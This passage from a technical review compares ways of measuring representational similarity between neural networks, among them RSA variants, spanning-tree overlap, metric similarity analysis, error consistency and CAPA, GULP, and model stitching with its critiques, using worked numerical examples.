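Two artificial examples show that the score can be higher at either scale. Wu and Khosla placed 20 points in five classes. When they moved the classes around but kept the arrangement within each class, the local score was 1.00 and the global score 0.14. When they kept the classes in place and swapped the points within them, the local score was −0.16 and the global score 0.93.

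Real language models resembled the second example, agreeing much better on the broad arrangement of sentences than on the order of distances within small neighbourhoods. Across 16 models on ordinary web text, the score was about 0.10 when each neighbourhood covered 0.5% of the sentences, about 0.31 at 20%, and about 0.53 for all pairs.

The binary weights exaggerate this difference. They retain pairs that are close in at least one network, so any retained pair that is distant in one network must be close in the other. If two networks are unrelated and k is small, about half of the retained pairs are close in the first network and at random distances in the second, and the other half are the reverse. If the ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, each network's ranks have a variance of 5/48 among these pairs, and their covariance is −1/16. The chance score is thus about −0.6 instead of 0, so a score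 of 0.10 is about 0.7 above chance.

The graded weights do not have this problem, because they multiply one factor from each network and so leave unrelated distances uncorrelated. Wu and Khosla found the same rise from local to global agreement with these weights, which is better evidence that the difference is real. The size of the difference is still hard to interpret, because distances within a neighbourhood vary less than distances overall, so the same amount of noise lowers their correlation more.

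These results are compatible with the Aristotelian hypothesis. Wu and Khosla compared agreement on near and distant pairs within the same sets of models, whereas the hypothesis concerns which kind of agreement grows as models improve. Local agreement can grow faster than global agreement and still be lower.

Models can agree about closely related sentences even when their local agreement is weak. Wu and Khosla ran ordinary RSA on groups of sentences that shared a linguistic property. The average was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning, 0.48 for a varied set, and 0.33 among sentences with the same syntactic form but different content. Sentences that a linguist would group together need not be close neighbours in a network, so the two ways of defining "local" give different results.

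### From distances to connections

Topological RSA, the two-threshold method of Lin and Kriegeskorte, also changes the influence of near and distant pairs, but it does so by transforming the distances themselves. Between the lower threshold l and the upper threshold u, a distance d becomes

(d − l)/(u − l),

with 0 for anything shorter and 1 for anything longer. With l = 1 and u = 2, the distances of 1, 2 and 2.24 in network A become 0, 1 and 1. The two cats merge, and the truck is equally far from both. The researcher then compares the transformed tables as in ordinary RSA.

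Lin and Kriegeskorte compress small distances because measurement noise can easily produce them. They compress large distances because once a brain area can distinguish two stimuli perfectly, moving their representations further apart does not help. In a space with many dimensions, a linear readout can also separate almost any grouping of well-spaced clusters, whatever their exact arrangement. Lin and Kriegeskorte expect large distances to vary more between individuals because there are many directions away from a point but only one towards it.

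The test of the method was to identify the source of a set of responses. In simulations, the source was one layer of a neural network, and the candidates were layers of other networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. In brain scans, the source was a visual area in one person, and the candidates were areas in other people. The transformed distances were robust to noise and individual differences, but they identified the source at best about as well as the original distances. If large distances differed between individuals only by accident, compressing them should have helped more clearly.

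Topology can also describe the whole cloud. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that k-NN overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper uses the overlap between minimum spanning trees, which is global but ignores exact distances.

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. An algorithm can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless a path already connects them. The tree for N inputs has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common. In both A and C, the tree links the first cat to the second and the second cat to the truck, so the score is 1, even though the second cat has a different nearest neighbour in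 each network.

You and colleagues found that the overlap between trees generally rose with model capacity after calibration, as k-NN overlap did. They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link or neighbour the weight

w = exp(−|ln d − ln d′| / τ),

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two networks, each relative to that network's typical large distance. As they lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 and 0.0001, the scores fell and the trend flattened. They concluded that networks converge in which inputs they relate, both locally and globally, much more than in the distances between them.

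The stricter settings, however, penalise even small mismatches heavily. At τ = 0.01, a 1% mismatch reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 10% mismatch reduces it to less than 0.0001. Nearly all pairs of models will therefore score close to zero, which makes a trend hard to detect. The results at τ = 1, where a 10% mismatch gives a weight of 0.91, are more informative about moderate agreement.

Shi and colleagues challenge the claim about global structure. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link by which the input can join. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these grew with model size. The overlap between trees is therefore mostly another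 measure of local agreement.

Shi and colleagues arrange such comparisons by strength, according to what must match exactly.

| What must match | Metric that uses it | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| All distances, up to one overall scale | Linear CKA | nothing |
| The order of all distances | RSA with Spearman's correlation | the distances, if their order stays the same |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | k-NN overlap | the order within the k neighbours and among all other inputs |
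| The links of the spanning tree | Tree overlap | any distances, if the same tree remains the shortest |

Two representations that match in the first row also match in all the others, and two that match in the second row also match in the two below it. Representations can have matching neighbours but different trees, or matching trees but different neighbours.

### Distances along the surface

The metrics described so far generally start from straight-line distances or angles in activation space. These belong to a manifold's extrinsic geometry, which depends on how the surface sits in the space around it. Intrinsic geometry depends only on distances along the surface. Bending a sheet of paper changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry, because distances along the paper stay the same.

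A strip of paper 6.28 units long and 1 unit wide can be rolled into a tube of radius 1 so that its short edges almost touch. The straight-line distance between those edges is then close to zero, but the distance along the paper is still 6.28 units. For points spread evenly over the strip, linear CKA between the flat and rolled versions is 0.43 and Procrustes similarity is 0.57. The k-NN overlap would stay close to 1 for small neighbourhoods in a dense sample, since only points near those edges gain new neighbours.

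A flat plane and a Swiss roll, which is the same plane rolled into a spiral, have the same intrinsic geometry but different shapes in the surrounding space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) use this example in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*. They argue that intrinsic geometry reveals more about a network's computations because it describes how the network warps its inputs rather than how it folds the result. Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), compares this warping at each point.

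The method assumes that a few coordinates describe the inputs, such as the angle of a cup and the brightness of the light. Let J be the Jacobian of the network, the matrix that records how each unit's activation changes with a small change in each coordinate. The pullback metric is

G = JᵀJ.

If the input moves by a small step v, the activations move by a squared distance of vᵀGv. Adding up the lengths of many small steps gives the length of any path along the surface. Rotating activation space by Q does not change G, since (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ. Rolling up a sheet does not change G either, because every small step keeps its length.

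To compare the matrices G and G′ of two networks at the same input, MSA solves

Gv = λG′v.

Each solution λ is a ratio of squared lengths and shows how much further the first network moves the activations than the second when the input changes in the direction v. The distance between the matrices, called the spectral ratio, is

d = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

Suppose G is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and G′ is the identity. The first network doubles lengths along one coordinate and preserves them along the other, while the second preserves lengths along both. The values of λ are 4 and 1, so d = 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. If the first network doubled lengths in both directions, both values of λ would be 4 and the distance would be 0.

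MSA averages this distance over the manifold, which in practice can be done with a sample of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1, satisfies the triangle inequality, and does not depend on the coordinates used for the inputs. For example, measuring the cup's angle in degrees instead of radians changes both G and G′, but not λ.

### What intrinsic geometry distinguishes

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on two kinds of solution to the same task, sorting points from a square into classes. They trained networks with one hidden layer, starting some with small random weights and others with large weights. Networks that start with small weights tend to learn features of the data (rich learning), whereas those that start with large weights can solve the task while staying close to their initial state (lazy learning).

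The rich and lazy representations were almost identical under Procrustes analysis, but under MSA they were much less similar than those of two networks of the same kind that started from different random weights. Unlike the lazy networks, the rich networks had drawn points towards the centres of their classes and warped the space near the boundaries. When Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also varied the number of classes and the initial weights, MSA similarity fell steadily as more of these conditions differed. RSA and CCA did not show this pattern.

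These results show that MSA can detect how a small network was trained when extrinsic metrics cannot. It is less certain whether MSA measures more important differences, because it depends on slopes rather than positions. Suppose one network copies a square with sides of length 2, while another adds a fine ripple that shifts each point by 0.01·sin(50x) along the x-axis. No point moves by more than 0.01, so CKA and Procrustes similarity stay close to 1, and a linear readout would hardly be affected. But the ripple changes local lengths by up to 50%, so the MSA distance is about 0.27.

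The second experiment was a memory task in which recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and state-space models (SSMs) received two angles in sequence and had to reproduce them after a delay. Both kinds of model update an internal state over time, but the SSMs in this test did so with linear equations inside each block. The pairs of angles formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because each angle returns to its starting point after a full turn.

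Within each model, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared the shape of the torus at different moments. Only the RNN kept a similar intrinsic geometry throughout the delay. They suggest that the SSM's geometry changed because linear dynamics cannot hold a ring or torus of stable states, so the SSM may store the angles in a rotating pattern that shears over time.

Adding time as a third coordinate let MSA compare geometry and dynamics together. MSA then grouped models of the same architecture and separated trained from untrained ones. Under RSA, a trained RNN was equally similar to trained and untrained SSMs. Under dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how states evolve, untrained RNNs were most similar to trained SSMs. MSA's separation of these models does not establish that its explanation of the memory mechanism is correct.

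### What metric similarity analysis misses

The formula for the spectral ratio creates a blind spot. Suppose that at every input p,

G(p) = c(p)·G′(p),

where c(p) is a positive number that may vary from one input to another. Then every λ at p equals c(p), their ratio is 1, and the MSA distance is zero. The geometry level requires metrics to ignore one overall change of scale, but MSA also ignores changes of scale that vary from place to place, as long as they are equal in all directions.

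A Mercator map of the world has this kind of distortion. It doubles lengths in every direction at a latitude of 60 degrees and preserves them at the equator, yet the MSA distance between the map and the globe is zero. Similarly, MSA could not distinguish a network that expanded the space around a class boundary equally in all directions from one that did not. To locate the warping in the rich networks, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also examined the volume element, √det G, which measures local expansion.

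The problem is worse on a one-dimensional manifold. There is only one λ at each point, so the smallest and largest are the same and the distance is always zero. If only the angle of the cup varies, MSA cannot distinguish between any two networks that respond smoothly to every change of angle. One remedy, which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino allow, is to replace the spectral ratio with a scale-dependent distance between matrices. Dividing each network's G by its average size first would remove the overall scale but keep the local differences.

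MSA also requires more information than CKA or RSA, because computing J requires the network's function as well as its activations. For brain recordings, this means first fitting a model to the responses, which usually takes a dense sample of stimuli, whereas RSA and CKA can work with a sparse one. You et al. do without the function by estimating local distances from the covariance of nearby activations. They describe this as one possible model of the geometry, not the only correct one.

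The inputs must also lie on a known low-dimensional manifold. Nobody has a short list of coordinates that describes all natural photographs, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest studying low-dimensional slices. For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, they created a two-dimensional surface by blending four text prompts in varying proportions. The comparison applies only to that surface, and other prompts could give a different result.

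## The function level: outputs, probes and stitched networks

"Function" has two meanings in work on neural networks. A network's realised function is the input-output map it computes. A layer's decodable functions are those that a readout could compute from its activations. Replacing the final weights of an image classifier with random numbers ruins its realised function, but a new readout could still recover every category from the earlier layers. Two classifiers can also have the same realised function but different decodable functions, for example if they label every photograph identically but only one retains the background colour in its hidden layers.

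HRSA's function level covers both. Zero-shot accuracy and exact agreement of behaviour concern realised function, whereas linear probes and mutual information concern decodable functions.

Some researchers use the word "functional" more loosely. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) call two layers functionally similar if the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between them is small. This distance measures how much the distances within two sets of points differ under the matching that best preserves them. It doesn't change under rotations and reflections, so it belongs to the geometry level. It also doesn't depend on which input produced which point, so a layer that swapped the positions of cats and trucks could be at distance zero from the original.

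### Agreement between outputs

Comparing outputs requires no access to activations or weights, so it works for commercial models that researchers can only query. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish hard predictions, which name one class for each input, from soft predictions, which give every class a probability or score.

For hard predictions, the simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which two networks assign different classes. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so two classifiers with error rates of 5% disagree on at most 10% of inputs, however differently they work.

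High accuracy also produces agreement by chance. Suppose two independent classifiers are each 90% accurate on a two-class task. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the inputs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With two classes, wrong answers always match, so the classifiers agree on 82% of the inputs. If each were 60% accurate, they would agree on 52%.

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020, called error consistency, to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain it as follows. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and let q₁ and q₂ be their accuracies. Then

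c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂),

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means that two networks' errors overlap no more than those of independent networks would, and 1 means that they overlap completely. If two classifiers agree on 91% of the inputs in a two-class task, κ is 0.50 when both are 90% accurate but 0.81 when both are 60% accurate.

The correction assumes that independent networks are equally likely to fail on every input, but real test sets mix easy and hard inputs. Suppose two classifiers are always right on 80% of the inputs and each have an independent 50% chance of being right on the rest. Each is 90% accurate, and they agree on 80% + 10% = 90% of the inputs. Their κ is 0.44, even though they have nothing in common except which inputs are hard for them.

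For soft predictions, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions p and q, averaged over the inputs:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two output distributions is zero only if they are identical. Two networks that give two classes the probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) make different hard predictions, but their divergence is only 0.0008. The distributions (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) lead to the same hard prediction, yet their divergence is 0.62. Swapping the two distributions changes this value to 1.57. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and gives 0.19 for the same pair. Neither divergence corrects for accuracy, so two accurate and confident networks will have a low divergence because both put most of the probability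 on the right answer.

### A chance-corrected measure for language models

Goel and colleagues combine the chance correction with probabilities in a measure for multiple-choice questions, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the formula for κ but changes both of its ingredients. If two models give option o the probabilities p₁(o) and p₂(o), observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o) p₂(o).

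This is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own distribution. Chance agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (average of 1/(m − 1)),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options in a question. The last factor spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

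Unlike error consistency, CAPA distinguishes between different mistakes. Suppose two confident models answer questions with four options and get the same half wrong, but always choose different wrong options. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, because it depends only on whether each answer is right. For CAPA, observed agreement is 0.5 and chance agreement is 1/3, so the score is 0.25.

Because CAPA uses probabilities this way, two identical models need not score 1. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every question and spreads the rest evenly, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0. When the two copies draw their answers separately, they agree no more often than the formula predicts for independent models. A low CAPA between uncertain models is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently, and a near-zero divergence between their output distributions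 would show that they do not.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models had higher scores, meaning their mistakes overlapped more than their accuracy alone would predict. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty does not explain the trend.

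In a second experiment, nine language models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct. Judges gave better marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA. After correcting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. CAPA is computed from multiple-choice questions, but it also predicts these marks on free-text answers. The correlations cannot establish that similarity causes the better marks.

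### Refitted and transferred probes

A linear probe can detect information that a layer holds but the network does not use, which output measures miss. How to interpret the probe's result depends on whether the researcher fits a new probe for each network or reuses one across networks.

Consider a probe that predicts targets y from a centred activation matrix X with N rows, using ridge regression. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. Its predictions for the inputs are P_X y, where

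P_X = X(XᵀX + NλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

An invertible linear transformation A of the activations changes this matrix to

P_XA = X(XᵀX + Nλ(AAᵀ)⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Without a penalty, λ is zero and A cancels out, so a refitted probe gives exactly the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation, as long as XᵀX is invertible. With a penalty, A cancels out in general only if it is orthogonal (AAᵀ = I), because stretching a direction reduces the weights the probe needs to use it, and so reduces the penalty. Many researchers add such a penalty to prevent overfitting, but it also changes the probe's invariance from that of CCA to that of the geometry level.

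Two refitted probes can each be right on 90% of the inputs but wrong on different ones, so comparing only their accuracy can hide differences. Measuring the error consistency between their predictions would detect these differences. A probe can also decode information that later layers never use, so high accuracy does not show that the network relies on that information.

A transferred probe keeps its weights w, so its predictions stay the same under a linear transformation A in general only if Aw = w, as Proposition 7 of Chan and colleagues states. A rotation usually violates this condition, even though it preserves all distances and the predictions of every refitted probe. If the rotation turns w by an angle θ, the transferred probe keeps cos θ of its original signal and picks up sin θ of whatever varies in a perpendicular direction. A quarter turn removes the signal, and a half turn reverses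 it. In a layer with 1,536 units, a random rotation typically gives a cosine with an absolute value of about 1/√1,536, or 0.03, so the probe performs close to chance.

A transferred probe tests only whether two networks share readout directions, which is narrower than testing function in general. Like a raw-level metric, it is sensitive to the choice of axes, but it examines only the directions that matter for one task, so a rotation that leaves the probe's weight vector w unchanged does not affect its result.

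Refitting the probe on the second network makes a low transfer score easier to interpret. If the transferred probe fails but the refitted one succeeds, the second network has the information in a different direction or at a different offset. If both fail, the information is probably missing or can no longer be read by a linear probe.

### GULP: every regression task at once

Any probe depends on the researcher's choice of task. Two layers might support the same readout for topic but different readouts for sentence length. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), short for "GULP is Uniform Linear Probing", removes this choice by defining a distance over all regression tasks of bounded size.

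They first centre each representation and scale it so that the mean squared length of its rows is 1. For each possible target, they imagine fitting one ridge regression to each representation, with the same λ, and measuring how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The distance is

d_λ(X, Y) = max over y of √( mean of (P_X y − P_Y y)² ),

where y ranges over all targets with a mean square of at most 1. This compares the predictions themselves, so two representations that are equally accurate but wrong on different inputs are not at distance zero.

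No one could test every target, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues give a formula that makes this unnecessary. For a sample of inputs, it is equivalent to

d_λ(X, Y) = ‖P_X − P_Y‖,

the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Their paper treats this as equal to the maximum above, but in general it is larger, because it adds up the squared differences over a complete set of uncorrelated targets instead of finding the worst one. It still guarantees that no single target produces a greater difference.

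For networks A and B from the earlier example, which differ by a rotation, the formula gives 0 for every λ. For A and C, whose second unit is four times as large as A's, it gives 0 without a penalty and 0.32 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the largest difference for any single target is 0.23.

The penalty λ controls how much each direction contributes. Along a direction with variance v, ridge regression keeps a share v/(v + λ) of ordinary regression's prediction. At λ = 0.01, a direction with 10% of the total variance keeps 91% of its prediction, while one with 0.1% keeps only 9%. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that GULP without a penalty gives the same information as CCA, and that it approaches a version of CKA when λ is large. For any λ above zero, the distance is zero only if an orthogonal transformation connects the two representations. Requiring all penalised readouts to agree therefore gives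 the same invariance as the geometry level.

In experiments with λ = 0.01, GULP grouped ImageNet-trained networks by architecture, such as ResNets and EfficientNets. The distance between two independent networks also decreased as they trained on the same data. Because GULP covers every task, it includes targets that nobody would want to predict, such as an arbitrary number for each photograph. Two representations could therefore be far apart under GULP but equally useful for every practical task.

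### Joining two networks

Model stitching combines the two meanings of function by testing whether the later layers of one network can perform their usual task with activations from another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it in 2021 to compare networks with the same architecture but different training. *Model Stitching* extended this approach to layers of different shapes.

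The procedure has five steps:

1. Take two trained networks, f and g. Cut f after layer i and g after layer j.
2. Keep the early part of f and the late part of g, and freeze their weights.
3. Insert a new layer T, the stitch, between them. For an input x, the joined network computes g_late(T(f_early(x))).
4. Train only the stitch, usually to predict the correct labels.
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with that of g.

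If the stitched network is at least as accurate as g, researchers call the two networks compatible at that layer. The result can depend on the direction of stitching, since f may stitch into g more successfully than g into f.

In convolutional networks, the stitch is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear mixing of channels at every position in the image. Bansal and colleagues added normalisation before and after it. They kept the stitch simple because a deep network in its place could learn the task by itself, whatever f and g contained. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests checking for this by stitching from a network with random, untrained weights.

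The set of permitted stitches determines which transformations of f's activations leave the score unchanged. As with a linear readout, replacing the stitch T with A⁻¹T compensates for an invertible linear transformation A of the activations, but only if A⁻¹T is also permitted.

| Permitted stitches | Changes in f's layer that leave the best possible score the same |
|---|---|
| None, activations pass straight through | none in general |
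| Permutation and positive rescaling of units | permutation and positive rescaling |
| Orthogonal transformations | orthogonal transformations |
| Affine maps | all invertible affine transformations |

Stitching can therefore use the invariances of any level. Godfrey and colleagues used the second type, joining convolutional networks by permuting and rescaling channels. A transferred probe is an example of the first type, with a linear readout replacing g's late layers.

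An affine stitch from network f into network g, placed just before g's final classifier, is equivalent to a refitted linear probe on f if the columns of the classifier's weight matrix W are linearly independent. For any linear readout M of f's layer, there is then a stitch T with TW = M. The joined network can therefore apply any linear readout to f, and g's weights don't limit the result.

### "Functional Alignment Can Mislead"

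Many researchers interpret successful stitching as evidence that two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025) by stitching together networks they had trained to use different information. They first added a coloured background to each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Training set | Image | Label |
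|---|---|---|
| Correlated | digit on a background whose colour matches its class | digit and colour agree |
| Digit | digit on a random background | digit |
| Colour | random digit on a coloured background | colour |
| Colour-Only | coloured background without a digit | colour |

They trained ResNet-18 networks on these sets, then stitched each type of network into one trained on the Digit set, using the Correlated images to train and test the stitch. Every stitched network was more accurate than the Digit network alone at all five layers they tried. By the usual criterion, a network that classified by colour was fully compatible with one that classified by shape.

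The colour network might have passed on information about shape that it did not use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a Colour-Only network into one trained on greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images that contained no digits. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the joined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer.

They then replaced the first network with random numbers. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce 6,000 artificial activations per class. These also stitched successfully into the Digit network.

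The same happened with larger networks and real data. The table shows the percentage of correct first guesses when Smith and colleagues stitched into ResNet-50 networks before different blocks of layers. The last column shows the receiving network's accuracy on its own task, except in the third row, where it shows the stylised network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on stylised pictures was only 56.2%.

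| Stitched into | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network, ten classes | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary into stylised ImageNet network | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised into ordinary ImageNet network | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

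The birdsong network had learned to recognise ten bird species from images of sound frequencies. The stylised network had trained on pictures with misleading textures, which forced it to rely more on shape. Some stitches fail, as the last row shows. The researchers suggest that the stylised network did not separate the classes well enough, but they ran each of these larger experiments only once and did not tune the training.

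Their explanation is that stitching mainly requires well-separated clusters. If the first network puts each class in its own cluster, the stitch can learn to map each cluster to activations that produce the desired label. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the artificial clusters. They also stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of 7 counted as 8. This also worked, especially in later layers, even though the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

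High scores are unsurprising when the stitch comes just before the final classifier, because an affine stitch there is equivalent to a refitted probe. The successes in earlier layers are more informative, since the stitch's output must then pass through several frozen nonlinear layers. Training the stitch on labels makes success easier, because the stitch only has to produce activations that the later layers classify correctly, even if those activations are unlike any the second network would produce itself.

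Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their most extreme experiments depart from the usual procedure. Bansal and colleagues train the stitch on a task that both networks can perform, but the coloured images and random clusters have nothing to do with recognising digits. Only the experiment with Correlated images follows this procedure, and some information about shape may have leaked through in that experiment.

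The dispute is partly about what "similar" should mean. Smith and colleagues require two representations to capture the same patterns in the input. *Model Stitching* uses a looser definition, which Smith and colleagues summarise as the idea that representations useful for similar purposes encode similar information in some sense. On that view, colour and shape are interchangeable if both identify the same class. But a network that relies on colour will fail when the colours change, so stitching on the original images is a poor guide to whether two networks will behave alike on new images.

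### A stricter stitch

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and propose a repair. They argue that ordinary stitching cannot reveal which differences between images each network ignores. Their method adds this information:

1. For each training image x, start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the first network's layer gives almost the same activations as for x. Call the result x′.
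2. Run x′ through the complete second network and record its output.
3. Train the stitch so that the joined network reproduces this output for x′.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images and measure how well its outputs agree with those of the second network.

By construction, the first network barely distinguishes x′ from x. If the second network also responds similarly to both, the stitch learns much the same map as it would from ordinary images. But if the first network recognises a cat by one coloured pixel, x′ may contain that pixel but no visible cat. The second network then gives an unrelated output, and the stitch learns a map that does not work on real photographs.

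Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with three training targets: the second network's output probabilities, its activations at the join, and its activations at the join and in the later hidden layers. The correct labels cannot serve as a target here because they do not depend on how the second network responds to x′. Stitches trained on labels still worked about as well with the altered images as with the originals, which suggests that the altered images preserved what the first network uses to identify the class.

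They tested four ResNet-18 networks against the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network first trained without labels, and one trained on photographs with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching gave high scores in the deep layers for all four, even when the stitch was trained to match the receiving network's activations. Training the stitch on labels is therefore not the only cause of the problem. With the altered images, agreement fell more sharply for each successive network, and quickly reached chance level for the one trained with the coloured pixel.

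When the researchers added informative pixels that neither network had encountered before, ordinary stitches learned to use them. Stitches trained with the new method, on the altered images, did so much less, often hardly at all. The main findings also held for VGG-16 and vision transformers, and on a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check these scores against. They judged the method by whether it put networks with known differences in the expected order, and they studied only image classifiers. No training target was best for every architecture.

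Whether responses to the altered images should count as part of a network's function may also depend on how the network will be used. The images start as noise and need not resemble the training data, so two networks may treat all real photographs alike but respond differently to these images. The researchers found the highest agreement between networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Ordinary networks agreed less, which fits earlier findings that each develops its own invariances. Those differences matter to someone who expects unusual inputs or deliberate attacks, but they may make two networks look different even though the networks are practically interchangeable for someone who will use them only on ordinary photographs.

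## What similarity at one level implies at another

Chan and colleagues use HRSA's levels to separate changes in the axes, the geometry and the readout directions, which only makes sense if one can change without the others. The word "hierarchical" in the method's name suggests instead that the levels are nested, so that networks that match at the raw level also match in geometry, and networks that match in geometry also match in function.

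### Four points

Suppose that a layer with two units responds to four inputs with the activations

(2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1).

These points are the corners of a rectangle. Each input's label is the sign of its first coordinate, so a probe with weights (1, 0) classifies all four correctly. The table compares this layer, X, with three altered versions. One rotates X by 90 degrees, which gives (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). Another stretches X by multiplying the second coordinate by 4, and the last applies the stretch and then the rotation.

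| Comparison with X | Rotated | Stretched | Stretched, then rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of same-numbered units | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probe from X, applied unchanged | 2 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct | 2 of 4 correct |
| Refitted probe | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct | 4 of 4 correct |

The rotation preserves every distance, but the first unit now carries the old second coordinate. That coordinate is unrelated to the label, so the transferred probe performs at chance.

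The stretch has the opposite effect. Correlations ignore the scale of a unit, so they stay at 1, and the probe still works because it reads only the first unit. But points with the same label used to be 2 apart and are now 8 apart, while each point is still 4 from the nearest point with the other label. Every point therefore has a new nearest neighbour. The CKA score is

(16² + 16²) / (√(16² + 4²) · √(16² + 64²)) = 8/17 ≈ 0.47,

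slightly below the average of 0.49 that shuffling the rows would give.

Exact equality at one level implies equality at the next under certain conditions. If two activation matrices are identical, so are their Gram matrices and linear readouts. If only the Gram matrices are identical, the activations differ by a rotation or reflection, so refitted probes make the same predictions as long as any penalty on their weights treats all directions alike. Transferred probes may still disagree, and the networks' outputs may differ because they also depend on the later layers.

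With the usual metrics, a perfect score at one level does not guarantee a perfect score at the next. The guarantee holds only if every difference that leaves the first metric unchanged also leaves the second unchanged. Rescaling each unit by a different amount does not affect the correlation between same-numbered units, but it can lower CKA. Similarly, CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, but a probe transferred from the original representation can become less accurate.

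Scores close to 1 guarantee even less. Suppose the label is the sign of the second coordinate instead, and another network's second unit is always zero. That network's CKA with X is 0.97, but no probe can recover the label, because inputs with different labels have identical activations.

### From geometry to linear readouts

CKA still says something about function if one averages over many tasks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give each network its own best linear readout for a target z, a list of one number per input. The readout weights w maximise

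zᵀXw/N − ½(a‖Xw‖²/N + b‖w‖²),

where N is the number of inputs. The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target, a sets the penalty on strong outputs, and b sets the penalty on large weights. Harvey and colleagues then take the inner product of the two networks' outputs and average it over random targets.

Different penalties give several familiar metrics. With a = 0, the normalised average is linear CKA. With a = 1 and b = 0, it is the mean squared correlation from CCA. With a = 1 and b = λ, the average squared difference between the outputs is the square of the GULP distance. CKA therefore measures the average agreement between optimal linear readouts, for particular meanings of "optimal" and "average".

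With CKA's penalty, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so each unit's weight depends on its covariance with the target. Unlike ordinary regression, this does not correct for the unit's own variance, so directions with high variance produce stronger outputs. In the four-point example, X gives an output four times as strong for the first coordinate's sign as for the second's, while the stretched layer does the reverse. Both layers allow perfect readouts of both signs, and for either sign alone their outputs are exactly proportional. The CKA is 0.47 because the layers differ in the relative strength of the two outputs.

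The average is also taken over targets that are uncorrelated across inputs, so two nearly identical photographs are as likely to have opposite targets as two unrelated ones. Most real tasks give similar photographs similar labels. Harvey and colleagues show that if the targets instead have covariance K_z, the average agreement is tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_X and K_Y are the Gram matrices after the normalisation that the penalty implies. A researcher interested in a particular family of tasks can therefore use that family's covariance as K_z. The analysis covers linear regression, and Harvey and colleagues leave linear classifiers for future work.

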